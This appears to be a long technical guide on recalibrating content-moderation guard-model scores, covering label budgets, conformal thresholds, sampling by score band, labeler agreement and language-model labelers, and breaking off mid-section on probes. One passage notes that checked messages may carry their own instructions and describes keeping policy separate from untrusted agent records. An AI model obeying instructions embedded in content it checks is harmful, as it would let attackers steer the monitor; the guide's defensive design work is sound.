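Roitman (2026) writes in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* that 50 labeled examples recover most of a model's calibration quality in a new setting, and advises practitioners to collect 50 to 200. Roitman credits the finding to Li and Yang, but the preprint number in the reference leads to their paper on worst-case rates, which has a different title from the one cited. The experiments in that paper are simulations with 8 to 256 labels per question, and the paper does not report the finding Roitman describes.

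*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) doesn't support the number either. Li, Khandelwal and Guu trained a separate language model to predict another model's accuracy at each confidence level, given 20 unlabeled questions from a new mix of subjects. The 20 questions need no labels because the training used 20,000 artificial mixes built from labeled questions. An operator with one deployment has no such collection of labeled domains.

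The results on XED show that 50 labels can be enough when both classes are common. But in the invented deployment, 50 random labels contain only one violation on average. The intercept's standard error is then about 1.2, which makes the odds uncertain by a factor of more than ten.

### Limiting the false-positive rate

Setting a limit on false positives takes fewer randomly sampled labels because nearly all messages are safe. A conformal threshold with limit α can flag messages only if α(n + 1) is at least 1, where n is the number of messages labeled safe. A limit of 1% therefore requires at least 99 such messages. With exactly 99, the system flags only messages that score above all of them.

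The false-positive rate then averages 1% but varies widely between samples. It exceeds r only if none of the 99 safe labels came from the highest-scoring share r of safe messages:

P(false-positive rate > r) = (1 − r)^99

If the threshold is the k-th highest of n safe scores and there are no ties, the false positive rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For example, if the threshold is the highest of 99 safe scores, the distribution is Beta(1, 99), and the rate exceeds 1% in 37% of samples, 2% in 14% and 3% in 5%.

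The threshold can also be much too strict. In 90% of samples, the rate is between 0.05% and 3.0%. If scores within each band are unrelated to whether a message is a violation, the system would catch 6% of violations at the low end of this range and 69% at the high end.

The operator's 392 safe labels narrow the range. For a 1% limit, the conformal threshold is the third-highest score among them, so the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(3, 390) distribution. The rate still exceeds 1% in a quarter of such samples and 1.6% in one in twenty. At 1.6%, the system would raise nearly 1,600 false alarms a day instead of the 980 that the limit allows.

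An operator who wants to be 95% sure that the rate is below α can use the highest safe score as the threshold and collect enough labels that

(1 − α)^n ≤ 0.05

If the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among the examples labeled safe, 299 such examples are enough to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 1%, and 59 are enough for a limit of 5%. The operator already has enough for both, but the threshold for the 1% limit will usually be higher than necessary. With 299 safe examples, the false-positive rate averages 0.33%, so the system catches fewer violations than it could. With 1,049, the operator can set the threshold at the sixth-highest score with the same 95% confidence, and the rate averages 0.57%.

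*ConformalGuard* measured how the number of calibration examples affects its BERT email classifier at a limit of 1%, using random subsets of the 2,000 legitimate messages. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across these subsets.

| Legitimate emails | False-positive rate | Share of phishing and spam caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% ± 0.6 | 98.8% ± 1.2 |
| 500 | 0.6% ± 0.3 | 99.4% ± 0.2 |
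| 1,000 | 0.6% ± 0.2 | 99.5% ± 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.6% ± 0.0 | 99.5% ± 0.0 |

At 100 emails, the standard deviation equals the mean, as the Beta distribution predicts. The last row shows zero only because every subset of 2,000 contains the same 2,000 emails. A fresh sample of that size would still move the rate by about 0.2 percentage points. The share caught barely changes because the classifier separates the two kinds of email almost perfectly. It would vary much more for a guard model with more overlap between classes. *ConformalGuard* recommends collecting at least 1,000 legitimate examples and having people review everything until the operator has them.

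### Limiting the miss rate

The same formulas apply to misses, with unsafe labels in place of safe ones. A conformal limit of 10% on the miss rate requires at least nine unsafe labels, but the operator's 400 random labels contain only about eight on average. The operator would need about 460 random labels on average to find nine unsafe ones, and about 730 to be 95% sure of finding them.

Even then, the realized miss rate follows Beta(1, 9) and exceeds 28% in one sample in twenty. To be 95% sure that the miss rate is below 10%, the operator needs 29 labeled unsafe examples, which means labeling about 1,500 randomly sampled examples. A 5% limit requires 59 unsafe examples (about 3,000 random ones), and a 1% limit requires 299 (about 15,000 random ones).

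More labels cannot make a 10% limit on missed violations practical in this deployment, because 24% of violations score in the lowest band, along with 95% of the traffic. With nine labeled unsafe examples, the threshold for that limit is the lowest of their scores, which has a 92% chance of falling in that band.

Measuring a miss rate takes many labeled violations. If the guard model catches six of eight violations in a sample, the estimated miss rate is 25%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 65%. Estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 70 violations, which means labeling about 3,500 random examples if 2% are violations. Estimating it to within 5 points takes four times as many.

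### Checking calibration

The check that needs the fewest labels compares the number of violations in a sample with the number the scores predict. The raw scores in the deployment average 0.039, so if they were correct, 400 random messages should include about 15.6 violations, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The true average is 7.9 violations per 400 messages. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the scores if the sample contains ten or fewer violations, which happens in about 83% of samples. Four hundred labels are therefore usually enough to show that the scores are too high overall.

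Finding errors at particular scores is harder. The usual measure, ECE, is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because the observed share in each bin differs from the true share by chance. Suppose 300 labels have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and fall into ten bins of 30. A bin's observed share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/30), and √(p(1 − p)) averages 0.39 across the bins. The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is 0.80 standard deviations, so

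expected ECE ≈ 0.80 × 0.39/√30 ≈ 0.057

An operator who measured an ECE of 0.06 on this sample would have no evidence of miscalibration. The ECE expected by chance falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels. It is 0.031 with 1,000 labels, and getting it below 0.01 takes about 9,800. Using fewer bins also lowers it, but wider bins can hide real errors that cancel within a bin.

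The operator can simulate what ECE would be if the model were perfectly calibrated. To do this, the operator keeps the scores, draws artificial labels from the stated probabilities, calculates ECE, and repeats the draw several hundred times. The measured ECE is evidence of miscalibration only if it is higher than, say, 95% of the simulated values. When Khan and Misri did this, the cutoff was about 0.05 for a group of 681 questions and 0.20 for a group of 25. Only two of their four groups had an ECE above the cutoff.

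Chance alone produces a much lower ECE on random traffic from the deployment. With 400 labels and three bins that match the score bands, a perfectly recalibrated guard model would show an ECE of about 0.008 on average, because outcomes in the lowest band hardly vary. As before, that average mostly reflects messages the operator would never flag.

Debiased estimates subtract the expected noise. Kumar and colleagues, who proposed scaling-binning, use the squared gap in each bin. If a bin has m labels, an average score s and an unsafe share q, its corrected squared gap is

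(s − q)² − q(1 − q)/(m − 1)

For a bin of 30 labels with an average score of 0.50 and 18 unsafe labels, the raw gap is 0.10 and its square is 0.0100. The noise term is 0.24/29 = 0.0083. Subtracting it leaves 0.0017, equivalent to a gap of 0.04. Some bins give negative values, which the operator should keep when averaging over bins, because replacing them with zero would bring back the bias.

The corrected estimate still varies by chance. In the example with 300 evenly spread scores, the average corrected squared gap of a perfectly calibrated model has a standard deviation of 0.0027. The average has to reach about 0.0045 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, which is equivalent to a gap of 0.07 in every bin. Detecting gaps half as large takes four times as many labels.

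Confidence intervals for individual bands are often more useful than one overall number. Suppose the operator's 400 labels include 16 messages in the middle band, of which three are violations, and four in the upper band, of which three are violations. The exact 95% interval for the share of violations is 4% to 46% in the middle band and 19% to 99% in the upper band. Estimating each share to within 10 percentage points takes about 62 labels from the middle band and 81 from the upper one. The operator would need 8,100 random labels to get 81 from the upper band, but only 143 labels in total by sampling within the two bands.

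Intervals for ECE itself need more care. Khan and Misri resampled their questions and got a 95% interval of 0.062 to 0.103 around an estimate of 0.073. The interval extends almost three times as far above the estimate as below it, probably because resampling adds more noise to a measure that noise already inflates.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *T-Cal* that a finite sample can reliably reveal miscalibration only if the true recalibration curve is sufficiently smooth. Otherwise, the curve could alternate above and below the diagonal so rapidly that the errors cancel in every bin. If the curve's slope is bounded, the smallest detectable error shrinks as n^(−2/5), so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many labels. An operator who assumes that any error has the shape of a Platt curve can instead test whether the slope parameter is 1 and the intercept 0. Halving the detectable error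 then takes four times as many labels.

### Label counts by goal

The table lists the counts for the invented deployment. Each limit holds only on average over samples unless its row gives a confidence level. The last column shows roughly how many random messages an operator would have to label to get the required mix.

| Goal | Method | Safe labels | Unsafe labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
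| Odds within a factor of 2.3 | Intercept only | 392 | 8 | 400 |
| Odds within a factor of 1.5 | Intercept only | 1,765 | 35 | 1,800 |
| Slope within 0.3 | Platt scaling | 392 | 8 | 400 |
| False-positive rate of at most 1% | Conformal threshold | 99 | 0 | 100 |
| Same, with 95% confidence | Highest safe score | 299 | 0 | 305 |
| False-positive rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence | Highest safe score | 59 | 0 | 60 |
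| Miss rate of at most 10% | Conformal threshold | 0 | 9 | 460 |
| Same, with 95% confidence | Lowest unsafe score | 0 | 29 | 1,500 |
| Miss rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence | Lowest unsafe score | 0 | 299 | 15,000 |
| Miss rate measured within 10 points | Count of misses | 0 | 70 | 3,500 |
| Detecting that raw scores are too high overall | Comparison of totals | 392 | 8 | 400 |
| Share of violations in the middle band within 10 points | Binomial interval | 50 | 12 | 1,550 |
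| Share of violations in the upper band within 10 points | Binomial interval | 24 | 57 | 8,100 |

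## Which examples to label and who should label them

Some counts in the last table are in the thousands because random sampling mostly draws messages that are clearly safe. The guard model already scores all traffic, so the operator can use the scores to decide which messages people should read.

### Sampling by score band

Uniform sampling gives every message the same chance of selection. For the invented deployment, the table compares uniform sampling with taking 200 labels from the lowest band and 100 from each of the others.

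| Band | Uniform: labels | Uniform: violations | By band: labels | By band: violations | Weight when sampling by band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 380 | 1.9 | 200 | 1 | 475 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 16 | 3.2 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Above 0.9 | 4 | 2.8 | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| All | 400 | 7.9 | 400 | 91 | |

Sampling by band finds about 91 violations instead of eight. But 91 out of 400 is 23%, which says nothing about prevalence until the operator corrects for the sampling. The usual correction is an inverse-probability weight, the number of messages in a band divided by the number labeled. Each labeled message in the lowest band represents 475 messages, so the estimated number of violations a day is

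1 × 475 + 20 × 40 + 70 × 10 = 1,975

The standard error of the estimated prevalence is √(Σ W²p(1 − p)/n), where the sum is over bands, W is a band's share of traffic, p is the proportion of violations in that band, and n is its number of labels. Sampling by band lowers the standard error only from 0.70 to 0.50 percentage points. The lowest band contains 24% of all violations, but its 200 labeled examples include only one violation on average, and this band accounts for 89% of the remaining variance. In 37% of samples, those 200 examples include no violations, and the estimated prevalence drops to 1.5%.

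Neyman allocation minimizes this standard error by making the number of labels in each band proportional to W√(p(1 − p)). Here it splits the 400 labels into 306, 73 and 21, which gives a standard error of 0.44 points.

The recalibration curve benefits much more. With 100 labels in each band, the standard error of the share of violations falls from 10 to 4 percentage points in the middle band and from 23 to 5 in the upper band. If the slope is known, the standard error of the fitted intercept falls from 0.43 to 0.16.

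This gain requires fitting the curve without weights. That is valid because examples were selected only by score, so at any given score, violations are as common in the sample as in the traffic. A weighted fit would have a standard error of 0.38, since it again depends mostly on the one violation in the lowest band. However, if the curve has the wrong shape, an unweighted fit will be most accurate where most of the labels are. With unlimited labels in these proportions, Platt scaling would estimate violation rates of 0.65%, 19% and 70% for the three bands. The estimate is slightly too high in the lowest band and almost exact in the upper one, where the operator has more decisions to make.

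Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, used this approach to estimate how common toxic comments were on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. They scored the comments with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, and had people label about 1,150 from each platform, oversampling some score ranges. They then fitted a Platt curve for each platform, applied it to every comment and averaged the results. In a simulation with a true prevalence of 20%, the method gave 20.4%, while averaging the raw scores gave 39.7%. The curves fitted to the real data differed somewhat between platforms, so one curve may not fit all of an operator's products.

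### Error rates need weights

If the 91 violations are used without weights to set a conformal threshold for a miss rate of at most 10%, the true miss rate will be higher than that. The unweighted rule passes messages that score below the ninth-lowest violation in the sample. Only one violation in the sample comes from the lowest band, so the threshold is the score of the eighth-lowest of the 20 in the middle band. If scores within each band are unrelated to whether a message is a violation, the system passes all 475 violations in the lowest band and about 305 in the middle one, which makes the true miss rate 40%.

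Wu and Resnick warn against this mistake. Oversampling high scores leaves the share of violations at each score unchanged, but it makes violations as a group appear to score higher than they do. The same mistake makes a threshold based on the false-positive rate much too strict. A threshold chosen to flag at most 1% of the 309 safe messages in the sample has a true false-positive rate of 0.03% and catches about 3% of violations. A threshold with a true rate of 1% would catch 44%.

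Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restores the guarantee. Each calibration example counts by its weight, and so does the new message:

p_unsafe(x) = (w(x) + weight of unsafe examples scoring ≤ s(x)) / (w(x) + weight of all unsafe examples)

In one of their experiments, intervals designed for 90% coverage covered 82% of cases after the mix of inputs changed. Weighting raised coverage to 91%, but coverage varied more from trial to trial. *Design-based conformal prediction* (Wieczorek, 2023) applies the method to survey samples, where the guarantee depends on knowing how the sample was drawn. The operator should therefore record each message's chance of selection when drawing the sample.

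In the deployment, a message from the lowest band has a p-value of at least 475/(475 + 1,975), or 19%, so the weighted rule passes nothing at a 10% limit. This is inconvenient but correct, because one labeled violation is too little evidence about a band that contains a quarter of all violations. Passing any message from that band would take about 430 labels from it, more than the whole budget.

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how much precision is lost to weighting. For the 91 violations it is 15, about twice what uniform sampling provides. Some theoretical guarantees imply a larger loss. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes an example in which the largest relative weight is 21, so any bound scaled by that weight effectively makes the calibration set 21 times smaller. The largest relative weight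 among the 91 violations is 22, so such a bound would effectively reduce them to about four.

Weighting adds little error to the estimated false-positive rate. The threshold for a 1% limit falls in the middle band, where labels are plentiful, and the standard error of the rate there is about 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for uniform sampling.

### Choosing examples near the threshold

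A label is most useful for a flagging decision when the message's probability is close to the cutoff. Active sampling uses the current fit to look for such messages, and may update the fit after every batch. If the operator always picks the messages closest to the cutoff, the others have no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for their absence. The operator can still use the labels to estimate where the curve crosses the cutoff, but not to estimate the prevalence or the miss rate.

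Selecting examples by anything other than the score can also bias the curve. Suppose a second filter flags 1,000 messages in the lowest band, of which 100 are violations. An operator who labels only the flagged messages would conclude that 10% of low-scoring messages are violations, when the true share is 0.5%.

Random selection with unequal but known probabilities avoids both problems. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that samples content in proportion to its views times (score^γ + ε). The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero, and a larger γ favors risky items more strongly. In production, using the score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the samples.

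Too large a γ makes the prevalence estimate less precise. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but at 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. In the invented deployment, precision suffers at a smaller γ. If each message has its band's average score, sampling by the square root of the score gives a standard error for prevalence of just under 0.5 points. Sampling by the score finds about 110 violations, but the standard error is 0.7 points, no better than with uniform sampling. Sampling by the squared score leaves two labels for the lowest band and raises the standard error to nearly five points.

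*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals generally lose their guarantee if people watch the results and stop labeling once the estimate looks precise enough. An operator without specialized statistical software should fix the number of labels in advance.

### Fitting and checking with the same labels

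A curve's log loss is lower on the labels used to fit it than on new ones, by roughly k/n for a curve with k parameters and n labels. Platt scaling has two parameters, so with 400 labels the difference is roughly 0.005, nearly half of the 0.012 improvement that Platt scaling makes in the deployment. But holding out 100 uniformly sampled examples would provide only about two violations for checking the curve.

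Cross-fitting uses every label both to fit the curve and to measure its error. The operator divides the labels into five groups, each with the same mix of score bands. For each group, the operator fits the curve on the other four and measures its error on that group. The average of the five errors estimates how well the procedure works, and the operator then deploys a curve fitted to all 400 labels. With labels sampled by band, each group has about 18 violations. The reported error still needs weights if it is meant to describe live traffic.

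*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) studied a related problem in which the same labels have to both train a predictor and correct its bias. Cross-fitting consistently gave more statistical power than setting aside some labels for training, and its confidence intervals varied less.

Cross-fitting helps most when the operator compares a few methods chosen in advance. It is less reliable after many rounds of adjustments, because the operator will eventually find a version that fits these labels by chance. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) guard against this in *Regime-Conditional Verification* when they update a correction for a guard model. They divide new labels between training and calibration, and accept the update only if it passes a check on a separate set.

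A Platt curve with a positive slope keeps the scores in the same order, and a conformal threshold depends only on that order, so the operator can use the same labels to fit the curve and set the threshold.

### Getting two people to agree

Before the main round of labeling, the operator can have two people independently label the same 30 or 40 messages from all three bands and discuss every disagreement. A disagreement usually points to a gap in the policy. For example, "No drug advice" leaves open whether a chatbot may repeat the dose printed on a package, so the operator could clarify it with "Unsafe if it gives a dose that is not on the package."

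Published projects add structure to labeling. Ding and colleagues wrote severity rubrics for FlexBench that refer to the clarity of the user's intent, the completeness of the action and the scope of the harm. Wu and Resnick gave prospective labelers five practice comments with experts' answers, then admitted only those who got four clear-cut questions right. Five people labeled each comment, and the majority decided its label.

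Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A low kappa can mean that the policy is ambiguous or that labeler training has failed, but kappa also depends on how common violations are. Suppose two people each make random errors on 5% of messages, so that they agree on 90.5%. In a uniform sample of the deployment's traffic, nearly everything is safe, so chance agreement is 87% and kappa is only 0.25. On the sample drawn by band, the same two people would have a kappa of 0.75. Kappas are therefore comparable only between samples with a similar share of violations.

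A high kappa doesn't prove the labels are right, because two people can misread a policy in the same way. Tian and colleagues therefore also compare labelers' answers with a reference set labeled by policy specialists.

Reviewers will sometimes disagree even under a clear policy, and how the operator resolves their disagreements affects what the curve estimates. If 60% of trained reviewers would call a message unsafe, a single reviewer will label it "unsafe" with probability 0.6, but the majority of a large panel will almost always label it "unsafe". The calibration labels should come from the same process that will decide real cases.

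### How label errors flatten the curve

Suppose a labeler marks a share r of violations and a share f of safe messages as unsafe, whatever their scores. Where the true probability is p, the share labeled unsafe is

f + (r − f)p

With random errors on 5% of messages, r is 0.95 and f is 0.05, so the shares in the three bands change from 0.5%, 20% and 70% to 5.5%, 23% and 68%. The lowest band changes most because it has the highest proportion of safe messages that can be mislabeled.

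When Platt scaling is fitted to the sample drawn by band, its slope falls from 0.78 to 0.49, and its estimate for the lowest band rises from 0.65% to 4.2%. Operators would then think that band worth flagging if they considered a miss more than 23 times as bad as a false alarm, but the correct threshold is 199 times. More labels with the same error rate would not help.

Having three people label every message and taking the majority would cut a 5% error rate to 0.7% if their errors were independent, but it would also triple the cost. Having a second person review every "unsafe" label in the lowest band would cost less. Of 200 labels there, about 11 would be "unsafe", and ten of those would be wrong.

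### Using a language model as the labeler

A language model that reads the operator's written policy can label far more messages than people can. Dobi and colleagues report that it cut the cost of labeling at Pinterest by more than 90%. Agreement with people depends on the task:

- Sandoval and Topcu compared GPT-5-Nano's judgments under a written policy with the human labels of two safety datasets. Agreement was 92% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 93% on WildGuardMix, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.77.
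- On Ding and colleagues' five severity tiers, the best of three models matched human labels for 70% of prompts and 63% of responses. GPT-5 matched 52% and 53%.
- Tian and colleagues found language models about as good as a single non-expert at judging adult content, but worse than specialists.

Even a good labeler gives misleading totals when violations are rare. If a model catches 90% of violations and wrongly marks 1% of safe messages, its labels would give a prevalence of 2.8% in the invented deployment instead of 2.0%. In the lowest band, they would give 1.4% instead of 0.5%.

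Prediction-powered inference uses a random, human-checked subset to remove this bias. Its simplest form is

estimate = average model label on all messages + average of (human label − model label) on the checked ones

Suppose the model labels 10,000 random messages and marks 2.8% as unsafe. People check 400 of them and find 8 violations, while the model marked 11 of the same 400 as unsafe. The estimated violation rate is 2.8% + (8 − 11)/400, or 2.05%.

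The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, but it can be less precise than using human labels alone. Under the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), using a model with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate raises the standard error in the deployment from 0.70 to 1.10 points. The simple form improves precision only if the false-positive rate is below about 1.8%. A tuned version multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ in both terms. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that with the best λ this version is never less precise than human labels alone, but the operator has to estimate λ from the same few labels.

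*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a rule of thumb for the tuned version. If model labels are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is about the squared correlation between model and human labels. The table applies their formulas to a model with 90% recall.

| Model's false-positive rate | Human labels saved at 2% prevalence | Human labels saved at 50% prevalence |
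|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 64% |
| 5% | 22% | 72% |
| 2% | 42% | 78% |
| 1% | 57% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 82% |

A labeler that works well on a balanced benchmark may therefore save little on live traffic. The guard model is also a predictor, and using its three score bands this way already saves 32% of the labels, more than a language model with a 5% false-positive rate would save. Weak judges save little even on balanced data. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers 68% of the time, which corresponds to a saving of about 13% if both choices are equally common.

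Combining a language model with sampling by band helps less than you would expect from the table. With a 1% false-positive rate, the model lowers the standard error of the prevalence estimate from 0.50 to 0.41 points, because it saves only 28% of labels in the lowest band, where the uncertainty is greatest. The method's standard confidence intervals also rely on a normal approximation, which Gao and colleagues caution can fail in small samples, and one violation among 200 labels is far too few for it.

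A language model may be more useful for finding violations that the guard model missed. If it reads 20,000 messages from the lowest band, it marks about 290 as unsafe, and about 90 of those are violations. People who check 100 of the marked messages will find about 31 violations, whereas 100 random messages from the band would include a violation no more than half the time. The operator still has to sample the unmarked messages, because both models will miss some violations.

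## What to do when one score is not enough

When residuals differ by category, or when many violations have low scores, an operator needs information that the guard model's score doesn't contain. The table lists ways to get it, roughly in order of how many local labels they take.

| Remedy | Access needed | Local labels |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each category | A category for every message | About 80 from the affected score band |
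| Regression on category scores | A score for each category | About ten violations per coefficient |
| Calibration within groups of similar messages | Scores and message embeddings | A few dozen in each group that needs its own correction |
| Policy written into the prompt | A guard model that accepts a policy | None for the prompt, the usual number for recalibration |
| Probe on the internal state | The guard model's activations | Thousands in the published test |
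| Fine-tuning | The guard model's weights and a GPU | About 500 to tens of thousands |

The operator can first test other guard models on the labels it already has. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guard models on examples that language models generated from more than 150 policy documents. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 83.5 on cybersecurity but 5.3 on rules from the EU AI Act, while the 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian scored 85.0 and 67.9. The comparison used verdicts rather than scores because several hosted services return no score. Some of the low results may therefore come from badly placed thresholds that recalibration could fix. AUROC on local labels is a better basis for the choice. If the operator sampled those labels by the old guard model's score bands, the comparison needs weights to correct for the sampling.

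### Separate thresholds and category scores

In the earlier fiction example, 3,200 permitted fiction requests and 800 forbidden dosage requests all had the same score. With 80 labels (64 safe fiction requests and 16 unsafe dosage requests), the 95% upper limit on the share of violations is 4.6% among fiction requests, and the lower limit is 83% among dosage requests. The operator can flag the dosage requests and pass the fiction requests unless a miss is more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

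On live traffic, software has to assign the categories. A tagger that mislabels 10% of each category would cause 320 false alarms and 80 misses a day. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, these errors are as bad as 1,040 false alarms a day, compared with 3,200 for flagging the whole band.

Some services return a separate score for each category, which makes a tagger unnecessary. If the operator's policy only drops categories, the simplest correction is to ignore their scores and recalibrate the highest of the others. For other differences, the operator can fit a logistic regression on all K scores:

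log-odds = b + a₁ logit(s₁) + … + a_K logit(s_K)

A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have ten cases of the rarer outcome per coefficient. OpenAI's moderation service returns 13 scores, so the regression has 14 coefficients and would need about 140 violations. Sampling 400 messages by score band finds about 91. The operator can cut the coefficients to three by using only two features, the highest score among forbidden categories and the highest among permitted ones. Such a regression can't help with a category the developer never considered, unless messages in that category happen to raise one of the existing scores.

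### Calibration within groups of similar messages

Clustering can separate kinds of messages without anyone naming the categories. An embedding model turns each message into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and an algorithm such as k-means groups messages with similar numbers. The operator then fits a recalibration curve for each group. The operator can use any embedding model, so this is possible even with a hosted guard model that returns only a score.

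*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published test, though it recalibrates an anomaly detector instead of a guard model. The detector learns what a chatbot's internal activations look like on safe inputs, sorts those inputs into 50 to 200 clusters, and scores a new input by its distance from the center of the nearest cluster.

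A single threshold worked badly because distances differed between clusters. For one chatbot, the threshold with an overall false-positive rate of 5% flagged no safe inputs at all in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe inputs, and more than half of them in another seven. Chen and colleagues therefore gave each cluster c its own slope and constant:

log-odds of unsafe = a_c × s + b_c

Many clusters contain few labels or none, so the fit adds a penalty,

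λ × [(a_c − a₀)² + (b_c − b₀)²]

where a₀ and b₀ come from one fit to all the labels. A cluster without labels keeps the global curve, and clusters with many labels can move away from it. Unlike a single curve, separate curves can reorder messages from different clusters.

The fiction example shows how labels outweigh the penalty as they accumulate. Suppose clustering separates the two kinds of request perfectly and the global curve gives both a probability of 20%. Suppose also that only the constant varies and λ = 1. With 13 fiction labels and 3 dosage labels, about what 400 random messages would provide, the estimates are 11% for fiction and 39% for dosage. With 64 fiction labels and 16 dosage labels, they are 5% and 71%. An operator with a cutoff of 10% would flag both kinds after the small sample but only dosage requests after the large one.

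Chen and colleagues tested their two detectors on unsafe inputs, ordinary safe inputs and two kinds of harmless text missing from the training data. They labeled 1% of the unsafe inputs and 1% of the new harmless text, and also used half of the ordinary safe inputs. For the simpler detector, AUROC across six chatbots rose from 0.27–0.75 to 0.96–0.99. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary safe inputs, its false-positive rate on the new harmless text fell from 12–92% to at most 4.1%.

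One percent of the unsafe inputs was about 3,100 examples, and an operator in the invented deployment would have to label about 155,000 random messages to find that many violations. With about ten examples each of unsafe inputs and new harmless text, AUROC still reached 0.73 to 0.89. But the uncalibrated detector was an easy baseline to beat, because it mistook much of the new harmless text for unsafe input, and that text was concentrated in one to three clusters. Chen and colleagues note that calibrating on so few labels could lower AUROC when all the safe test inputs resembled the training data.

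### Writing the policy into the prompt

Most guard models are never given the text of a policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that they infer the policy from labeled examples, so a new policy requires new training. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models that read a written policy and reason about it before labeling a message, according to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). More recent models of this kind include Mistral's Shieldstral, which *Iris Content Guard* (2026) uses as a baseline for a guard model trained on one 14-category policy.

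The policy has to stay separate from the message being checked, because the message may contain instructions of its own. In the tests for *SafePyramid* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard received the policy as developer instructions and the conversation as user input. *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard model for AI agents' actions, takes the policy as a system instruction and the agent's record in a section marked as untrusted.

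OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an F1 of 82.9 for the larger model on OpenAI's moderation benchmark and 79.3 on ToxicChat. The general-purpose model it started from scored 80.4 and 76.7. Each benchmark has fixed labels, so these results don't show whether the model follows a policy that differs from common ideas of safety.

*SingGuard* (2026), which describes a family of guard models from Ant Group, tests this directly. Each of its 2,000 test cases pairs content with a list of active rules. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for a general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and for SingGuard with and without written reasoning.

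| Usual label | Active rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, no reasoning | SingGuard, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | A new rule forbids the content | 52.4 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Safe | No rule forbids it | 94.4 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Unsafe | No rule forbids it | 73.8 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| Safe | A new rule forbids it | 38.0 | 54.2 | 57.0 |
| Average | | 64.7 | 72.0 | 74.2 |

SingGuard's higher average comes entirely from cases where a rule forbids the content. It flagged permitted content slightly more often than the general-purpose model did, and it missed 43% of the content that only a new rule made unsafe.

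*LPG* (2026) measured rule-following by deleting only the rule that an unsafe example broke, which made the example safe. DynaGuard-8B, a model that specializes in reading policies, then changed its verdict to safe in 36% of cases. The general-purpose Qwen3-4B did so in 64% of cases without written reasoning and 82% with it. The 64% may overstate how well Qwen3-4B follows rules, because its F1 under the full policy was only 26.9 and it may have already called many of these examples safe. Even so, specialized training evidently doesn't guarantee that a model follows the rules it is given.

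Suppose SingGuard's error rates with full reasoning applied to the fiction example. The fiction requests would usually count as unsafe but no rule forbids them, so the model would wrongly flag about 890 of the 3,200. It would also miss about 194 of the 800 dosage requests. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, each day's errors are equivalent to about 2,630 false alarms, compared with 3,200 for flagging the whole band. If a miss is more than about 12 times as bad, flagging the whole band is better.

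Reasoning is also slow. SingGuard took 7.3 seconds per example with full reasoning and 0.43 seconds without it. Processing 100,000 messages a day, one at a time, would take about 200 hours of computing per day with reasoning and 12 hours without. An operator could send only the 5,000 messages that score above 0.1 to the reasoning model, which would take about 10 hours but would miss the 475 violations that score below 0.1. SingGuard's hybrid mode reasons only when its first verdict has low confidence. It averaged 0.67 seconds per example and was correct in 73.8% of the rule-following cases.

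That confidence comes from the same formula as an ordinary guard model's score. *SingGuard* warns that the confidence may be badly calibrated when the data change, so the operator has to recalibrate every time they add a policy or change its wording. The first verdict is better to use because written reasoning tends to saturate the score.

Rewording a policy without changing its meaning doesn't require new labels. The operator can run the guard model on the same 400 messages with each version, fit a new curve for each, and compare their log loss. After testing dozens of versions, the operator should check the final choice on labeled messages that weren't used in the comparison. If the meaning of a rule changes, annotators have to relabel the messages it affects.

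### A probe on the guard model's internal state

A language model computes the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" from a long list of numbers called its hidden state. Llama Guard 3's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and the model's log-odds are essentially a weighted sum of them. A probe is a small classifier that weights the same numbers differently, so it can detect distinctions that matter to the operator but barely affect the score.

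Sandoval and Topcu use probes to predict when a guard model's verdict conflicts with the operator's policy. Their method, Regime-Conditional Verification, works as follows:

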